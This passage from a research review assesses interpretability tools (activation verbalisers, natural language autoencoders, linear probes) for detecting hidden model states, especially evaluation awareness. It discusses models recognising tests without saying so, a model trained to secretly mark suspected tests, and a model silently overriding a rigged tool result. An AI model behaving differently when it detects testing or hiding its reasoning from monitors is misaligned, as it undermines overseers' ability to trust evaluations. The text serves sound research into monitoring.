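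Training can also make a verbaliser less able to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained verbalisers on activations from models that already had a secret word, expecting the verbalisers to specialise in those models. When the target model readily gave hints, a standard verbaliser named the word in 94% of cases. A verbaliser trained on a model with a different secret named it in 71%, and one trained on a model with the same secret in only 35%.

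Many of these activations came from responses that contained clues, so the 94% is not evidence against text inversion. The drop to 35% is still informative, because the verbalisers were reading the same target models. A probe could predict the word from the failing verbaliser's own activations, and undoing the verbaliser's training in layers 18 to 23 made it more likely to name the word. The verbaliser may have failed to name the word because the word was present throughout training and so never helped it tell one answer from another. The effect was smaller for target models trained to refuse. But when an auditor trains a verbaliser on the model under suspicion, the verbaliser's failure to mention something is not good evidence that the model lacks it.

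### False claims in fluent descriptions

Natural language autoencoders can earn a high reward for a description that contains false claims. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the target model was processing a text about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text had not mentioned. They found that descriptions were right about general themes more often than about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes. They could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, because nobody can directly check claims about what the model was "thinking".

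Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how common such errors are. They had a language model divide the descriptions from four released autoencoders into claims and compare each claim with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

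This standard is strict for descriptions of activations, because a claim about what the target model predicts will come next can be correct even if nothing in the text so far supports it. Despite their errors, the descriptions were useful enough that a language model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training left the rate of false claims about the same. Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models and found that false claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. The two studies used different target models and different judges, so both findings may be correct.

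Lek and colleagues also identified a weakness in the reward. The reconstructor has to make a single guess, so the best possible reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the reconstructor guesses (1, 0). The squared errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. The description "horizontal" rules out the last two possibilities, but the remaining errors, 0 and 4, still average 2, so the description does not increase the reward even though it is true and informative.

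Their alternative adds random noise to the activation and rewards the description for helping a model to remove the noise. If the noisy activation lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" settles the matter. This changed the share of unsupported or contradicted claims as follows:

| Target model | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
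| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for predicting the text and the target model's behaviour. But most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward doesn't compare claims with the text either.

### Do individual claims affect the reconstruction?

Someone might hope that a good reconstruction vouches for the description behind it. If so, replacing a true detail with a false one should make the reconstruction worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, using the score

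r = (similarity − chance) / (1 − chance)

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the reconstructed activation and the real one, and chance is the average similarity to unrelated activations. The released autoencoder achieved an r of 0.84, which is the score that a similarity of 0.92 would give if chance were 0.5. Dingeto then changed one claim at a time and called it grounded if r fell by more than a threshold. Only 2.1% of the claims were grounded with a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02.

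Dingeto presents these figures as a lower bound because the reconstruction is not very sensitive. In a check with topics that the activations were known to encode, comparing reconstructions identified the right topic only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing the description barely affected the score, while masking its content words lowered it drastically, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the general subject. Many of the details may not have been in the activation, in which case the verbaliser invented them.

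In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) asked whether the descriptions could help a person choose between competing accounts of an activation. The test replaced the person with the reconstructor, which turned each account into an activation, and selected the account whose reconstruction was closer to the real activation. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the autoencoder's description with eight descriptions of other conversations. The correct description produced the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons.

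The original did much worse against copies with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", winning 60.2% of comparisons over 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so it includes the 50% expected from guessing. The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to whether a claim was true. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 1.78 degrees, while changing one claim increased it by 0.06 degrees.

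The test assumes that the original description is true, which is doubtful. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of claims from a released autoencoder for the same target model were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was already wrong, there is no reason to expect it to score better than "copyright", so the 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor does with true claims. Even so, the reconstruction score is not reliable enough to check a particular detail. Denamganaï also tested only claims that a reader could check against the conversation, which leaves open how well the method would work on claims about a model's plans.

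### Private codes

A claim in the explanation may be false even if the reconstruction depends on it. The verbaliser and the reconstructor are trained together, and this training could produce a code in which "red", for example, stands for something unrelated to colour. A person would read the word in its ordinary sense and be misled.

Dingeto looked for such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and market scenes, where the true content of every text was known, and found them in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately. The share of claims in the affected positions that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, which they would have lost if the new reconstructor were merely worse.

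The released autoencoder shows little sign of such a code. Denamganaï found that when another model reworded the autoencoder's descriptions, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the way towards that of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% of the way. About one rewording in 20 did far more damage, for no apparent reason. The paraphrasing and translation tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave little evidence of a code. The small artificial models therefore show that this kind of training can produce a code, but not that it usually does.

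Dingeto proposes training the target model with small linear classifiers attached, so that chosen content stays decodable from its activations. After this change, no private codes appeared in the artificial setting. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, 44% of the words that a new verbaliser reported as being in the context were actually there, compared with 6% without the extra training. A probe on the activations did better, and Dingeto recommends checking the verbaliser's claims against it. The remedy requires further training of the target model and covers only content chosen in advance. It also doesn't show whether the target model uses that content. In one test, patching the activation that held the content barely changed the model's behaviour.

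### Editing the description and changing the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend their descriptions with interventions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results, Δ, to the model's activation:

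h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

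The edit might have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed the description to say that even numbers were penalised. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector instead. The behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

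In these experiments, changing the described content changed the output, which is evidence that the model uses this information and not only that it can be decoded. The descriptions could still come from text inversion, because the reward formula was in the prompt and a verbaliser that had recovered the prompt could have written the same description. The experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbaliser. If the reconstructor can turn text about mice into a direction that affects the model, editing the description could change the output even if the verbaliser had only guessed at the rabbit.

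The researchers' other main defence concerns descriptions of the target model recognising a test. Nobody can observe the model's belief that it is being tested, so they changed conditions that should make that belief stronger or weaker. They steered the activations towards or away from it, compared 16 tests with ordinary use, and rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more natural. For example, they turned a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab.

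The descriptions changed as expected each time. For 10 of the 16 tests, they mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and for seven of those 10, the model's own writing never mentioned one. After the rewriting, the rate of mentions fell or stayed the same for all 11 tests, although several differences were small enough to be noise. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests.

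These results make it unlikely that the verbaliser mentions tests at random or out of habit, since its mentions follow the conditions closely. Text inversion is harder to rule out, because the text changes both when tests are compared with ordinary use and when a prompt is rewritten. A verbaliser that recovered an exam question from the activations could recognise it as one, whether or not the target model had. Adding a direction to the activations leaves the prompt unchanged, so the prompt alone cannot explain that result. But the verbaliser may have been reporting the added direction, so the result doesn't show that the target model held the same belief without it.

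Evidence from a method that does not use the verbaliser can help with this problem. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. However, the verbaliser could have recovered the sum and solved it itself, so the descriptions alone could not show where the 491 came from. An attribution graph of the target model showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and that these features influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

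## Why overlap and artefacts are hard to tell apart

In the rigged-tool case, researchers could check the verbaliser's description against an attribution graph because the graph did not depend on the verbaliser. With a probe, researchers often have only its score, and information overlap and a methodological artefact can produce the same score.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can tell a test from an ordinary conversation. She collects 200 multiple-choice exam questions and 200 requests from real users, and a probe separates them with an AUROC of 0.95. If the probe is reading the multiple-choice format from the activations, that is information overlap. But the format goes together with tests partly because of the data she chose. People also paste multiple-choice questions into ordinary chats, and some tests look like conversations. If another reasonable collection gave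 an AUROC of 0.60, the 0.95 would also be an artefact of her data set. She can't determine from the score alone whether the probe relies on the format or how much the result depends on her choice of data.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use (deployment).

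*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The probes also separated real prompts of both kinds, and the paper interprets this as a sign that current models represent the distinction internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from six newer models. In each model, a probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7.

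Two studies reached different results on whether larger models recognise tests better. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that probe scores rose with size. It excluded the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous, possibly due to test data in the models' training. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen 2.5 and found no steady rise. In Qwen 2.5, AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest.

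### The effect of the prompt's wording

Both studies used the difference of means between prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest deployment. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined how much the result depends on the wording of those prompts.

Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe deployment. Pairing every test framing with every deployment framing gave 36 directions for each model. The task text inside the framings was identical, so only the framing could make the directions differ. He built these directions for ten models from four families, but computed the main result about size on four Qwen2.5 models. To score a direction, he used the same 400 items as the earlier studies, half labelled as testing and half as deployment, and the formula

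score = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers

An AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7, because either separates the two groups. The table shows the scores for one test framing, which told the model that human supervisors were watching a trial, paired with three deployment framings:

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
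| A request to a live application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the agent framing would report that larger models recognise tests better, and one using the everyday chat would report the opposite. The models, task text and scoring items are the same in every row, so the change in the correlation's sign is an artefact of the choice of framing. Of the 36 pairings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

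Correlations based on four models can be extreme by chance. Noël therefore split the scoring items in half and calculated each pairing's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples, so the differences between framings are not noise from the items. This check doesn't show that the trends would hold for other models, because both halves used the same four.

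Noël repeated the experiment on two other families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. The correlations again ranged from clearly negative to almost +1, but 67% were positive for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2. A researcher who picked one framing for these families would therefore usually find that scores rise with size, but would sometimes find the opposite.

Noël attributes the disagreement between the two published studies to the choice of framing. His experiment shows that framing can produce either trend, but not that it did so in these studies. Both describe using a set of 203 contrasting prompts from the same earlier project, so their framing may not have differed. They also tested different models in their main analyses, which could explain the disagreement.

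### How much of the variation comes from the model

A variance decomposition divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Suppose one framing gives model A a score of 0.2 and model B a score of 0.1, while another framing gives A 0.1 and B 0.2. Both models average 0.15, and so do both framings. All the variation therefore comes from the interaction between model and framing, meaning that which model scores higher depends on the framing.

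In Noël's four Qwen2.5 models, differences between the models themselves accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and scoring items, so using more items would barely help. He calculated how reliably a score distinguishes models from

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, F is the variance from the interaction of model and framing, I is the variance from the interaction of model and items, and R is the remaining variance. The researcher averages over k framings and n blocks of items. If M = 1, F = 9 and the other terms are negligible, the reliability is 0.1 with one framing, 0.5 with nine and 0.8 with 36.

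In the real data, reliability was 0.018 with one framing. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, still below the usual standard of 0.8. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough to reach 0.8 if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest.

The 0.8% figure is imprecise because it comes from four closely related models. It was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. The figure also depends on how varied the framings are, and Noël wrote his to differ from one another.

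In a separate decomposition, Noël added 12 implementations of the method, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in details such as which layers they included, whether they dropped blank tokens and which line endings the file used. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. This part is clearly an artefact, since none of these details is a fact about the target model. The line endings alone changed the sign of one of Noël's main results during the project. Chaudhary and colleagues had found a similar effect in GPT-OSS-20B, which scored much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

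### A direction without content

The label also overlaps with the format in the 400 scoring items, because the items labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests. Noël trained a simple classifier on word counts, without any language model, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated a request. A probe could therefore score very well by detecting the format.

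To find out how high a meaningless direction would score, Noël used the prompts Manek had released. Each question appears twice, with different answer letters, and the real direction is the average difference between the activations for the two versions. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference before averaging, which removes the connection with testing but keeps the rest of the procedure.

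Across four models and two prompt formats, these content-free directions scored 70–116% as high as the published results. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other. The published score was clearly above the content-free scores for one model with one format and for two other models with the other format, but for no model with both. Manek's released code contains both formats, with no record of which one produced the published scores.

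This floor comes from both overlap and an artefact. The overlap is in form: the two kinds of item differ so much that even a random direction separates them slightly, with an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer. The artefact comes from the scoring rule, which takes the best of dozens of layers and counts separation whichever kind of item scores higher. On these items, a content-free direction could reach an AUROC of 0.72, so a best-layer result above 0.7 is hard to interpret without comparing it with such a direction.

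The high scores of small Qwen models could be due to overlap or to an artefact. If the models had seen the scoring items in training, their familiarity with the text would overlap with the label "test". If the framing happened to favour small models, the scores would be an artefact. Noël reasoned that familiarity should raise the scores under every framing, but the small models outscored the large ones under only 18 of the 36, which he considers too little to settle the cause. Manek had checked for memorisation and found that every model predicted the test items less well than a comparison set, the opposite of what memorisation would cause. But the two sets also differ in format, so this check has the same overlap as the scores.

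Noël limits his claim to what the score measures and did not test whether models represent that they are being tested. One published result held up in his reanalysis. When he subtracted the score expected from choosing the best layer, the correlation with model size reported by Chaudhary and colleagues fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. But he lacked the data to compare their models with content-free directions.

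He also found that two of the released score files seemed to have their rows and columns swapped, and that the sign of the published trend depended on which arrangement was correct. He contacted both groups, but neither appears to have replied publicly.

### Matching the format

A data set in which format and context vary separately can show whether a probe relies on format. Devbunova (2026) built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* It contained exam questions, ordinary user requests, requests that a language model had rewritten as exam questions, and opening lines from a conversational test. A probe trained only on exam questions and ordinary requests classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and none of the conversational test items. Rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout,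 not formal language.

When Devbunova trained a probe on all four groups, it misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all of the conversational test items. This shows that a probe can use the activations to separate the groups regardless of format, but not that the model recognises tests. The opening line of a dialogue contains little evidence that it comes from a test. The probe may have learned to recognise each source of text, since its training and evaluation examples came from the same four sources.

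The Effective Altruism Forum post *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* describes a simpler case. A probe for whether a model knows it is being monitored had an AUROC of 1.00. Removing a single tag from the prompt lowered this to 0.50, while removing a random passage of the same length made little difference.

Another problem is that these data sets label each prompt by its source, not by whether the model recognised it as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain labels for this recognition. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it believed someone was testing it, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations before the model wrote it.

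Directions built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56 across four sets of prompts. The best probe, trained on activations from reasoning that mentioned tests, reached 0.661. One of the directions built from contrasting prompts scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, but its prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the opening word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

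The symbol is also an imperfect label. The model used it for 99.7% of questions in one exam benchmark but only 5.0% of items in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so it may have learned to mark exam-like questions specifically. However, telling the model that it was not in an evaluation reduced the symbol's frequency to below 1% on every set of prompts tested, which would be hard to explain if the symbol depended only on format.

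The direction that scored 0.931 had a median AUROC of 0.485 across the four sets, but adding it to activations still raised the symbol's frequency on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.2%. A direction can therefore change a behaviour without reliably detecting the state behind it.

### What each check can distinguish

A high probe score has at least four possible explanations. The table shows the result expected under each explanation for five checks: training the probe on random labels, applying it to a model with random parameters, breaking the link between the property and a suspected correlate, rewording the prompt, and erasing the information the probe found. No single check distinguishes between the two explanations marked with an asterisk.

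| Explanation | Random labels | Random model | Matched data set | New prompt | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the property | Low score | Much lower score | Score holds | Score holds | Output changes more than in a control |
| The model represents the property but does not use it | Low score | Much lower score | Score holds | Score holds | Output changes no more than in a control |
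| The probe reads a correlate* | Usually a low score | Similar score, or lower if training made the correlate easier to read | Score falls | Score holds if the correlate remains | Output changes if the model uses the correlate |
| The score is an artefact* | High score if the probe memorises, otherwise low | Often a similar score | Score falls if the data set caused it | Score changes if the prompt caused it | Usually no more change than in a control |

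These predictions depend on each check working as intended. For example, a model may recover erased information in later layers, or the matched data set may contain a correlate that nobody noticed.

A low score on random labels rules out only memorisation. A high score on a random model could come from the input's format or from a scoring rule that takes the best score across many layers. If the score falls when the prompt is reworded, the old wording may have contained correlated information, or the result may have depended on the wording in some other way.

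To tell overlap from an artefact, a researcher would need to vary both the framing and the suspected correlate in one experiment. If the score fell on matched items under every framing, the likely explanation would be the correlate. If the score varied widely between framings on those items, the likely explanation would be the framing. Noël varied the framing but still scored items whose format gave away the label, while Devbunova varied the format but not the framing.

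Standard advice on probing would not reveal how much Noël's directions depend on the framings used to build them. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting whether results are stable across random seeds and data splits, and Noël's directions would easily pass such a test. Two directions built from the same framings with different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but the average similarity between directions built from different framings was only 0.37.

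### One causal graph for the data, the model and the probe

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, put the training data, the target model and the probe into one causal graph to try to separate what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. They trained a language model on programs of 6 to 10 instructions, such as "move" and "turn right", for a robot on a grid. The training text showed the state of the grid before and after each program, but never the states in between. They wanted to know whether the model had learned these intermediate states, such as the robot's position and direction.

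The rules of the grid can affect a probe's accuracy by three routes: through the text used to train the language model, through the labels used to train the probe, and through the labels used to score it. Only the route through the language model's training is relevant to what that model learned. To isolate it, imagine a world with altered rules, in which "turn right" makes the robot turn left. Let a(X, Y) be the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from world X and the probe's labels come from world Y. The effect of the language model's training is

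effect = a(true, true) − a(altered, true)

Measuring this would require training a second language model. Jin and Rinard instead keep the original model and train a second probe, with labels from the altered world:

measured difference = a(true, true) − a(true, altered)

If a(true, altered) is at least a(altered, true), the measured difference cannot exceed the effect, so a positive difference proves the effect is positive. An altered world is a valid baseline if it meets this condition and a(altered, altered) is at least a(true, true). Jin and Rinard met both conditions by permuting the meanings of three instructions, which makes the two worlds equally hard to learn.

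The correction reversed one comparison. A probe with two hidden layers was about 51% accurate when the number of instructions so far matched the length of a complete program in training, and about 58% accurate otherwise. The measured differences were about 15 and 7 points respectively, so the more accurate results depended less on what the language model had learned.

The method controls for one important kind of overlap. If the activations merely preserved the text of the program, a probe could learn either set of rules about equally well, and the difference would be close to zero. But the method can't always distinguish a state from a correlate that follows from the same rules. If the model represented only the robot's position and not its direction, the difference for direction could still be positive, because a robot that has travelled to the right has probably been facing right, and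 a probe might use this to guess the direction. The method also doesn't change any activations, so it can't show whether the model uses the states.

The researcher has to supply the causal graph. Jin and Rinard knew the rules of the grid exactly and could write alternative ones, but they point out how hard it would be to say what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb. For evaluation awareness, a researcher would have to specify how tests and ordinary conversations shaped the training text, and what that text would have been if they had shaped it differently. Much of the separation between testing and its correlates would then be an assumption the researcher had built into the graph.

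The choice of altered world can also affect the conclusion. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right turns, the differences they measured were noise around zero, which they attribute to the labels being too similar. They argue that one positive result from a valid baseline is enough to accept the hypothesis and that a negative result does not refute it. They apply similar reasoning to the probe's settings. Under this rule, a researcher who tried many baselines and settings would eventually get a positive result by chance, so the statistical test has to account for the number of attempts.

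### Checks in stages

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) proposed a five-stage procedure. Researchers first write down their hypotheses and what would count against them, then look for candidate features. They intervene to test whether those features affect the output, repeat the tests on different kinds of prompt, and finally measure how well the features work in a practical monitor.

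Munigety demonstrated this on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Some features in a sparse autoencoder were strongly active when a particular name was the recipient's and much less active when the same name was the giver's, so they did not only detect the name.

Interventions gave weaker results. On average, the model scored the correct name 3.71 higher than the other name. Removing one feature reduced this lead by about 0.7 on sentences where its name was the answer and had almost no effect on other sentences. Removing 15 features together reduced the average lead only to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name 98% of the time. Features that distinguished more sharply between recipient and giver tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56), but this is based on only ten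 features.

In the fourth stage, Munigety reworded the sentences to the form "it was John who handed a drink to". The features remained strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A feature can therefore still be detected in a new prompt while having less effect on the output, so researchers need to repeat the intervention as well as the activation measurement.

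The stages make it harder to mistake correlated information for information the model uses, but they do not by themselves separate overlap from artefacts. Researchers must state in advance how they will tell whether they have detected a property or only something correlated with it, and the procedure gives no general method for this. It also does not require tests on a model with random parameters or on a data set that breaks a suspected correlation.

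The final stage of the demonstration shows how an overlap can go undetected. Munigety tested ten features as monitors for whether the model was about to choose a particular name, and all ten had an AUROC of 1.00. The name was the recipient in the positive examples and was absent from the prompt in the negative ones. A program that searched the prompt for the name would also have scored 1.00.
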